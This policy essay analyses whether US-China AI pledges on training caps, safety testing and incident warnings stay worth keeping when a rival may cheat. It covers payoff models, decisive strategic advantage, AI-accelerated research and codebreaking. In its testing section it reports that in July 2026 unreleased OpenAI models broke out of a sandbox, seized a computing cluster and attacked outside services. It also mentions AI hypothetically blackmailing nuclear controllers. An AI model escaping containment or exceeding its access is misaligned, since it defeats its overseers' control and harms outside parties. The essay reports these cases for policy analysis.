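For the laggard this is a prisoner's dilemma. Its chance of winning safely is so small that more than tripling it by cheating is worth the risk. The leader loses 0.33 when the laggard cheats but would lose another 0.10 by racing in return, so its restraint loss is negative. The leader therefore does better to keep the pledge even if the laggard breaks it, but the pledge does not restrain the laggard. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports experimental support for this account of the laggard's behaviour, although in that game each player risks only its own ruin.

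The leader's comfortable position depends on what "pausing" means. In this model, a leader that pauses against a racing laggard still reaches superintelligence first two times out of three, so pausing is closer to very careful development than to a halt. If a pledge stopped the leader's work and the laggard was certain to win, the leader's payoff from pausing alone would fall from 0.57 to −0.30. Its restraint loss would be about 0.77, so it would do far better to race.

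The 15% risk is also a modelling choice. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. They contrast this with a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of control, and an earlier survey that put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Fifteen per cent lies within that spread, but the surveys give no reason to prefer it to other values there. Changing the figure also changes how much speed a state gains by racing, because in the model that gain grows with the risk the state takes. At 5% instead of 15%, the range of C that produces Subversion in the worked case widens to between about 0.23 and 6.08. A laggard would then cheat even if it thought a catastrophe was six times as bad as victory was good.

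### Cheaters who are not afraid

In all of these models, the danger deters a government from cheating only to the extent that the government believes in it. A rival that underestimates the danger is both more likely to cheat and more harmful when it does. In the RAND example, if the true loss from catastrophe is 2 but one government believes it is 1, that government expects 6.6 from cheating and 6 from complying. It therefore cheats, and the faithful state gets 2.4, whereas it would have got 3.4 if the loss were really 1.

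Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect this kind of mistake. They consider loss of control a grave danger, but think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it. Early success in controlling AGI might also make governments complacent, as decades without nuclear war have. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which counts against the sceptics' account of its motives. But a state may be holding back because it doubts that superintelligence is possible, and it could start racing as soon as it changed its mind.

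Another cheater might take the danger seriously and trust its own engineers to manage it. With no rival visibly close behind, a secret project under a cap may have time for tests that an open race would not allow. But it can't ask outside researchers to look for faults, and it has to finish before somebody discovers it. Conitzer doubts that researchers clearly foresaw several of the safety failures seen in leading models over the past two years. That is a good reason to distrust engineers' confidence, but a government could still act on it.

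The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does not rely on fear alone in Plan A, its proposed agreement between the two countries. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks China shares many of its worries and would welcome an enforced tie because China is behind. The group has still tried to design a deal that would hold even if each side expected the other to cheat as hard as it could.

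A state that is rightly afraid of superintelligence may still want a model slightly better than its rival's. RAND, Roussel and colleagues, and Katzke and Futerman all treat the choice as one between racing and not racing, but a real cheater could exceed a cap by a little and stop. Suppose that each step of capability above the cap adds 1 to the cheater's power and takes 1 from the faithful state's, and that n steps do 0.1n² of expected damage to each state. The cheater's net gain, n − 0.1n², is greatest at five steps, which leave it 2.5 better off and the faithful state 7.5 worse off. If the danger is twice as great, the cheater still exceeds the cap but stops after half as many steps, which leaves it 1.25 better off and the faithful state 3.75 worse off.

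Lowering the cap would not solve this problem, because the first steps above a lower cap would be safer still. The danger would deter small breaches only if the first step above the cap were already hazardous. For example, if each step did 1.2 of expected damage to the cheater, the cheater would lose by taking the first one. A ban on superintelligence comes closer to meeting this condition than a low cap on computing power does, provided that both governments roughly agree on where the dangerous step lies.

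## The view that the answer depends on the pledge, with safety testing as the test case

Both the sceptics and the writers who count on a shared danger argue mostly about limits on how capable AI may become. Many pledges contain no such limit, so some writers want to know what a pledge would require before they decide whether it is safe to keep.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the two governments to discuss a short list of technical problems, including cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. They adopt the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would test its models or hold back their development as it thought wise, rather than in exchange for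 the other doing the same, and would tell the other how it did so. They reject a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, more modestly, America's. They don't want a binding treaty or even shared norms. They don't discuss betrayal, but their approach has an advantage if it happens, because a state that tests its models for its own reasons still has those reasons when its rival cheats.

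The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, has published 23 recommendations on AI that automates AI research, chosen to meet five criteria. One criterion is that a measure should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely. This guards against being wrong about AI but not against being cheated, because a measure could have few downsides if the danger turned out to be small and still be ruinous if China ignored it. Another criterion does concern betrayal, since it requires that a measure not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries. IFP wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid progress, but it doesn't ask either government to commit to them. It also wants tighter controls on chip exports, to extend an American lead that it puts at about eight months.

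### Four tests for a self-standing pledge

Whether a pledge is self-standing depends on its restraint loss, P − S, which for a real promise has several parts. While the rival cheats, each month of compliance costs the faithful state k in money, delay and forgone uses of AI. It also brings a benefit, b, that doesn't depend on the rival, such as fewer accidents at home. The rival may gain ground because the faithful state is still holding back, which hurts the faithful state by h a month. After an exposure time of t months the faithful state drops the pledge, but some damage, L, may last. So

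P − S = (k + h − b)t + L.

This gives four questions to ask about any pledge:

1. Does compliance cost little (a small k)?
2. Does its benefit arrive without the rival (a large b)?
3. Does the rival's breach win it little (a small h)?
4. Can the faithful state reverse course quickly (a small L)?

For the third question, h should include only what the rival gains because the other side is still bound. Harm that a cheater would do anyway cancels out of P − S, as the danger of catastrophe did in the RAND model. A pledge doesn't have to do well on every question, since a large benefit can outweigh a substantial drawback.

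### What a testing pledge would require

Neither government has promised the other that it will test anything. Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue didn't mention testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose each government went further and promised that no developer on its territory would release an advanced model until somebody had tested it for dangerous abilities.

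Such tests would mainly cover three areas. Cyber tests measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Biological tests include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, and IFP reports that today's models significantly outperform human virologists on these questions. Autonomy tests measure whether a model can carry out AI research on its own and whether it stays within the limits its developers set.

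A test just before release can come too late for the last of these dangers. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during training and internal testing. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. A pledge about release would not have prevented this. To cover such incidents, the two governments would have to require tests before developers used models internally, which would interfere more with research.

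How long testing takes depends on what the testers are looking for. The US government has a 30-day early-access programme, which IFP cites as a way to find and patch software flaws before attackers have the same tools. IFP also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that evaluates advanced models, at least $84 million a year, about what Anthropic pays SpaceX for two days of computing. The developers' own testing would cost extra, but the comparison suggests that delay matters more than the price of the tests.

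Both countries already do some safety testing. Elmgren and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that CAISI has agreements with the major American developers to evaluate their models before release, and that China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, oversees security assessments before deployment. California and New York have passed laws that require leading developers to publish their frameworks for managing risk. Companies from both countries signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A pledge would therefore burden each state only with the testing it would not have done anyway. The size of that burden depends on what the pledge counts as a test, because an assessment can satisfy a regulator without examining a model's biological or cyber abilities.

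Anthropic's handling of its Claude Mythos model shows how testing can be useful without a promise from the rival. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. It let selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their own systems, and the group grew to 150 in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Nine weeks after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards against sensitive cyber and biological queries. The partners could fix their software whether or not any Chinese developer was testing its models.

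The benefit is temporary, however. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, so holding back the American model allowed only months of preparation.

A rival that secretly skipped its tests would get its models to customers a few weeks sooner, but its own population would be among the first exposed to any dangers the tests would have found. The faithful state might lose some sales. It might also suffer attacks by people using the untested model, but abandoning its own tests would not stop those attacks. If it wanted to leave the pledge, it could release its next model without waiting for tests.

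China may have more to gain than the United States from testing its own models, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them. A developer can't recall such a model. But Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable from public use in June, three days after releasing it, when the US government restricted foreign access to it.

### Weeks of delay against months of lead

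If the American lead is eight months, a 30-day wait would use up about an eighth of it. For China, the same wait would widen the gap from eight months to nine. The damage is smaller if the developer can use the model internally during testing, because research on its successor can continue. The developer then loses mainly a month of sales.

Delaying a model's public release for testing need not delay its use in defence, because a model can be used defensively while it is being tested, as Mythos was. This answers an objection Bessent might raise to the delay. According to AsiaOne, he argued after the Shenzhen summit that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using for cyberattacks.

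The comparison of weeks with months can be wrong in several ways. Delays add up if work on each model has to wait until the previous one has passed its test. Suppose that both countries produce a new generation of models every four months, and that a 30-day test lengthens the faithful state's cycle to five months. If that state starts eight months ahead, or two generations, it will lose its whole lead in 40 months, during which it will produce eight generations and its rival ten. If testing overlaps with work on the next model, the delay stays at one month however many generations pass. A pledge that ruled out this overlap would impose a waiting period between models, and would therefore restrain training.

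A fixed delay also sets the faithful state back further as progress speeds up. IFP describes a possible future in which automated research produces a jump in ability as large as Mythos every week. The faithful state could then fall four such jumps behind during one 30-day test.

The effect of the pledge is harder to judge when a model fails. A month's delay may become indefinite, and the value of blocking the model depends on what the rival has released. While the faithful state is ahead, keeping a dangerous model from the public denies attackers an ability they can't get elsewhere. Once the rival has published an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers can use that one, and the block protects almost nobody. So the rival's breach can shrink b, and the laggard has more reason to fear this than the leader. A pledge that still allowed governments and vetted defenders to use a failed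 model would keep much of its value. If failure also barred the developer from building a more capable successor, the pledge would restrain training, and the sceptics' argument would apply in full.

Sharing a model's test results creates a different problem, because it gives away more than explaining how to test for a dangerous ability. Results can reveal what a country's best models can and cannot do, and detailed cyber results might include flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The former US officials Chow cited valued the dialogue partly for such insight into China, and Chinese officials can presumably hope for similar insight into the US.

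If the rival replied with invented scores, the faithful state could stop sharing but could not take back what it had sent. IFP points out that each side may have an incentive to claim falsely that it is managing risks. A promise to exchange results therefore depends on the rival's honesty in a way that a promise to test may not. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that reveals no sensitive details. IFP thinks leading companies in both countries already know most of the general technical measures of AI progress, but it would be more careful with recent breakthroughs.

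### Warning a rival that may never warn back

The two governments have agreed on a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and chip export controls were left out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Both governments announced the channel within a week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "SI incidents" and the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents".

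The American proposal concerned incidents that count as national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but the agreed version does not define "incident". By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be, or what the recipient of a warning should do.

They have no existing standard to adopt. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident calls for international coordination, and proposed some in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. The LessWrong forum post *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* describes one such scheme, which applies eight criteria in sequence, beginning with whether AI helped cause the event. Elmgren and Koh would limit alerts to sudden events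 that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response.

The OpenAI breakout in July would have been a hard case. It may not have met Elmgren and Koh's definition, since it isn't clear that it required a large-scale response. But if the models had attacked a Chinese company, Beijing might have suspected the US government, and Washington would have had good reason to explain quickly. American officials might not have known about the incident, though. IFP notes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose it. In July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions with compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. Bills introduced in Congress in June and July 2026 would require reports to the federal government. Until such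 a law is in force, the United States could fail to give a warning without cheating, because a company hadn't told it about an incident.

Suppose one state warns faithfully and the other never does. The faithful state admits an embarrassing failure and may reveal something about what its models can do, but it reduces the chance that its rival will mistake an accident for an attack. If that chance would be p without the warning, the harm from a mistake is m, and the harm from disclosure is d, then a warning that removes the risk is worth sending whenever pm is greater than d. This is true whether or not the rival sends warnings. The faithful state would like to receive warnings too, but staying silent would not get it any.

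A hotline helps only if the rival answers, though. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate defence line require 48 hours' notice, which could be far too slow if an AI system were spreading through computer networks. Elmgren and Koh therefore want a dedicated channel that civilian agencies run and use regularly between emergencies. They would make it voluntary and limit it to technical facts, which would also keep d low.

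The greater danger is that a state will misinterpret its rival's warnings or silence. If it took silence as proof that nothing had gone wrong, it could be worse off than with no channel at all. A rival could also launch a cyberattack and report it as a malfunction. A state can avoid most of this harm if it keeps doing its own monitoring and checks every warning it receives.

### Whether a costless promise achieves anything

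Promises that do well on all four questions are open to the objection that signing them changes nothing. If both states would test their models without a pledge, both get R either way. MacCarthy and Schonander come close to conceding this when they discuss the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. They write that the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, while each had its own reasons for the policy.

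Such a pledge can change how useful testing and warnings are, even if the objection is right that it may not change whether a state tests or sends warnings. Imagine that one government reports every case in which an AI system breaks into a computer without permission, and the other reports only cases in which people die. Both are honest, yet each will misread the other's silence. A common threshold would solve this with little burden on either government, but neither can create one alone. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue and list shared definitions first among its functions. The others are routine exchanges, notification procedures and a joint review after each incident. They model the dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces hold regular talks on safety at sea.

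Another reply is that officials need practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. A 2024 Lawfare article made a similar case for an AI hotline, arguing that it could help build a shared culture of using hotlines. The unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 show why such a culture would be valuable, but also that installing a line doesn't create one. Meetings can fail too. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade.

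A pledge might also help a government keep up safety testing that benefits it. If a new minister or a developer impatient to release a model wanted to drop the tests, officials who wanted to keep them could point to the promise made abroad. This reply is weaker than the other two. A president can ignore a political promise, and some in Washington dislike any foreign commitments on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, warned after the September agreement that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Defending tests at home mainly as America's half of a bargain with China is also risky. If China cheated, opponents of testing could say that the bargain was over, and the United States might give up tests that were still worth doing for its own protection.

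## Whether a secret lead could be decisive

A state loses weeks if it tests its models and its rival doesn't, but it could lose much more, even its independence, if it keeps a training cap that its rival secretly breaks. That would happen if the cheater gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. The faithful state could then do nothing about the violation, even if it found it.

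Even a small chance of a decisive lead matters. Let m be the ordinary loss from staying bound, D the loss from being dominated, and p the extra chance of domination that a state accepts by complying instead of racing. The restraint loss is roughly m + pD. If D is 100 times m, a p of 1% doubles the restraint loss. A government can therefore refuse a cap because of a decisive lead it thinks is unlikely. But it should count only the extra chance, since a state that races openly may also lose and be dominated.

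### What the word "decisive" has meant

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI*). Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that his forecast was influential in Washington. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Chinese projects with a lead would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

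Anthropic, Amodei's company, had made a milder claim four months earlier. Its *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be "enormously advantageous". But it also describes the contest as having no finish line, and accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. Such a lead would be very valuable, but not decisive in Bostrom's sense.

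Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, complains in *The Race to What?* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without explaining how, that a better model would lead to military domination. There are at least five possible explanations. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Route | What must be true | From model to usable power |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Each advance speeds up the next by more than new ideas get harder to find | Weeks or months, but the product is only a better model |
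| Cyber operations | The rival's vital systems have flaws that it cannot repair or isolate in time | Days to weeks |
| Weapons design | The cheater can build the new weapons in large numbers | Weeks for software in existing weapons, years for new ones |
| Disabling nuclear forces | Almost no weapon survives an attack that nobody could rehearse | Probably years |
| Economic growth | The cheater outgrows its rivals for a long time | Years to decades |

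### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the best recent evidence on the first route. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI assistance explained perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

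Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The public evidence is weaker. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. Much of the public evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

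If progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by far more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from software that uses it better. If software supplied half of the earlier progress and only software has sped up, it must now be improving three times as fast. Finding improvements takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power is fixed, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labour needed further. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast, close to the twelvefold gain that its staff report informally.

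In the same model, a secret project with a quarter of an open developer's computing power for experiments would make discoveries half as fast, unless it had four times as much research labour.

METR's estimates led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying Anthropic's pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

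Most of the group's simple extrapolations point to the second half of 2027, and one based on Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity points to mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure, and a later date when they also require a smaller speed-up in May 2026. These methods are not fully independent, because most rely on METR's findings or Anthropic's own data. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling may contain errors.

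If AI progress runs at twice its old pace, a state that hides a breach of a training cap for a year gains what would once have been two years of progress. If the pace doubles again after six months, it gains three years. It is uncertain whether the pace will keep rising. METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

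### Cyberattacks and codebreaking

A better model gives a state power only when the state applies it, and the quickest application is cyber operations. Anthropic expects that if a model gained a new skill at finding software flaws, a government could deploy that skill in "weeks, not years". It argues that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Claude Mythos first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

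Defenders can use such models too. With Mythos's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A faithful state's permitted models might find some of the flaws a cheater was saving for an attack. Once the cheater used a flaw, the victim could study and repair it. To be decisive, an attack would have to cripple the victim's government or armed forces long enough for the attacker to do something more permanent.

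Codebreaking can stay secret for longer, because a state that intercepts messages can decrypt them at home without leaving a trace. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, provided a real example of a narrow advantage in late 2026. In July, when such work was still public, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using Mythos. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

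The next findings were more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government, which referred to the findings publicly on 2 December. The companies named no algorithm and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

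Two American companies and their government knew for some time about weaknesses in systems that the rest of the world was relying on. Nobody had promised not to do this research, and no public evidence suggests that Washington used it against another country. It is also not publicly known whether the weaknesses would let anyone read real messages. If a cheater's hidden model found something that did allow decryption, the cheater could start exploiting it without building a factory or touching its rival's computers.

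Such an advantage would be harder to keep than to find. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third with a comparable model might do the same. To keep the secret, a government would also have to leave much of its own country exposed. The US government instead urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist quantum computers, which the companies say does not share the weaknesses. That warning helped American banks and government agencies, but it also alerted China.

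The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the move to new cryptography was already under way. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what they found and are hurrying, do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. A faithful state that had received no warning could stay exposed for longer, and a cheater that had stored the state's old messages could still read them after the state switched. This could greatly help the cheater in a negotiation or a war, but it would leave the faithful state's missiles in place.

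### Weapons and economic growth

Amodei's AI-driven drones need factories as well as software. Bauschard says a country also needs minerals, components, energy, trained engineers, supply chains, organised military units and a way to move the equipment to the battlefield. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose 2023 study Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, doubt for similar reasons that any state could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. Anthropic's "weeks, not years" is more plausible for software that improves the targeting or coordination of drones a state already owns. A software lead would therefore be most useful to a state that already has a large drone fleet.

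Slow production alone does not protect the faithful state. Suppose each state needs two years to turn a design into a working force, and the cheater gets the design a year before the faithful state. The cheater will then have the force a year earlier too, just as it would if production took a week. The two years help because the faithful state's intelligence services can notice new factories, flight tests and exercises during that time. The faithful state can then disperse its forces or build defences without first matching the cheater's AI model.

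Economic growth would be harder still to conceal. AI might shorten research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, as Anthropic expects, and then automate much of the work in the economy. If two economies of equal size grew by 30% and 5% a year, the faster one would be almost three times as large as the other after five years and about ten times as large after eleven. No large economy has come close to growing by 30% a year, and shortages of energy, minerals or factories could prevent it. But if it did happen, the rest of the world would notice within a year or two and want to know the cause.

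### Finding or disabling nuclear weapons

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a state that can destroy several of its enemy's cities is very dangerous to invade, no matter how poor it has become or how good the enemy's drones are. A decisive lead would therefore have to defeat nuclear retaliation, either by destroying the weapons before launch or by stopping them before they reach their targets.

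Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might combine intelligence to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, or direct fast autonomous weapons against nuclear forces and the systems that command them. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports a similar argument that networks of aerial, surface and underwater drones could make missile submarines much easier to find. It also notes that even a low chance of one weapon surviving might deter an attack.

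An attacker that is very likely to destroy any one nuclear launcher may still fail to destroy them all. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or only 37%. At 99.9% per launcher, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one survives. These figures would not apply if the launchers could all fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in the command system, so a cyberattack on that system may be a greater danger than better tracking.

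Fearon replies that states can cut their nuclear command systems off completely from outside networks, use decoys, move weapons at random, or deliver them by means other than missiles. Fearon's main argument is that nobody could test such an attack in advance. It would happen once, against an enemy taking countermeasures, and an AI's prediction of success would depend on unchecked assumptions. Edward Geist's 2023 book on AI and nuclear deterrence reaches a similar conclusion.

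Fearon admits he has no answer if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. But he argues that if AI can do anything physics allows, racing to build it makes little sense either, since no country could trust its own leaders with such power. This is a fair reply to the most extreme scenarios, but it does not show that a hard-to-test attack would fail. The difficulty of testing would deter a cautious cheater more than a reckless one.

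If a state lost confidence in its ability to retaliate, that could do damage before anyone attacked. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, argues that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke a war even if such a strike was impossible. A nervous state might also automate its retaliation, as the Soviet Union did in part with its Dead Hand system. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents the argument that automation would deter an enemy hoping to destroy the command system first, and the counterargument that it would be highly dangerous. Automation would also conflict with any promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch. China has more reason than the United States to worry about losing its ability to retaliate, because its arsenal is much smaller.

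### How large the lead would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any level of AI would let a state defeat every rival below that level, as believers in a decisive lead often imagine. Perhaps AI at level 30 could overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The cheater would then need a large gap as well as a powerful model, and rivals could narrow the gap by copying or stealing its work. They could also sabotage or bomb its data centres. Extremely fast progress might create a large enough gap, but as Katzke and Futerman also argue, it would make loss of control more likely.

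Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this in a payoff table by lowering the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, which removes the temptation to cheat. But they leave the faithful state's payoff at 0, below the 1 it would get by racing too. If a lead is less likely to be decisive, being left behind should also hurt less. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, and being left behind may well still rank last, but a government deciding on a cap most needs to know how much worse it is than the other outcomes.

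Secrecy also makes it harder for a cheater to dominate its rival without destroying it. The cheater has to threaten its rival, and the threat is hard to believe until the cheater demonstrates the hidden ability behind it. A demonstration ends the secret and gives the rival time to find a defence, unless the first use is overwhelming. Codebreaking avoids this problem because it works best in secret, but that also makes it useless as a threat.

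The routes therefore differ in how far they could lower S, the faithful state's payoff when it alone complies. Research, cyber operations and codebreaking could give a cheater a large advantage within an exposure time of a year. Complete domination seems much less likely in that time, because the cheater would also have to overcome nuclear retaliation. As long as the faithful state could still retaliate, it would have a good chance of avoiding conquest, but it might lose markets, allies and smaller wars.

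### What would settle the question

Several observations would help to show whether a decisive lead is possible:

- **The pace of research.** If METR's doubling holds for other developers and for less tidy tasks, and then grows, a short violation becomes more dangerous. If no superhuman AI researcher has arrived by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed down, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have failed.
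- **The time from model to use.** Governments could record how many months pass between a model's first showing a militarily useful skill and armed forces' using that skill at scale.
- **Independent discovery.** If researchers outside the United States soon find the same cryptographic weaknesses, narrow advantages of this kind are short-lived.
- **Submarine tracking.** Naval exercises could show whether AI and drones can follow missile submarines continuously. Success against a few submarines would not prove that an attacker could destroy a whole nuclear force.

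The research evidence may become harder to interpret just as it becomes more important. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Outsiders also see only released models, and Mowshowitz notes that these alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Even people with access to private data can be unsure what it shows. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

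No exercise can show in advance that a disarming nuclear strike would work, so the best clue may be the precautions governments take. If nuclear powers began to disperse their weapons, add warheads or automate retaliation because of AI, it would show that they no longer trusted their existing forces to survive. They might be wrong, but a government with that fear would be unlikely to accept a training cap it could not verify.

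## How fast a secret lead leaks away

In recent years no AI developer has stayed far ahead of the others for long. Chinese companies have usually matched the best American models within a year, and models that anyone can download have followed the leaders at least as closely. If the same happened to a model built in breach of a training cap, the cheater's gain would be temporary, and the lasting damage to the faithful state (L in the formula for restraint loss) would be small. But the companies that caught up could buy, test and read about the models they were chasing, whereas a cheater would hide its model, so its lead could last longer.

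### How far behind the followers are

The research group Epoch AI has the longest record, which merges dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every leading model since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap is smaller between open-weight models and the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had estimated the previous October.

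The US government's testers at CAISI found a longer lag. In April they evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on their own set of benchmarks in five domains and judged it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) notes that CAISI's results show the gap growing over time.

Three months later the gap seemed to vanish. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular text ranking and cost 40% less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But K3 still trailed newer models.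 On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, by the count in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). American and British government testers also found K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models at cyber tasks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

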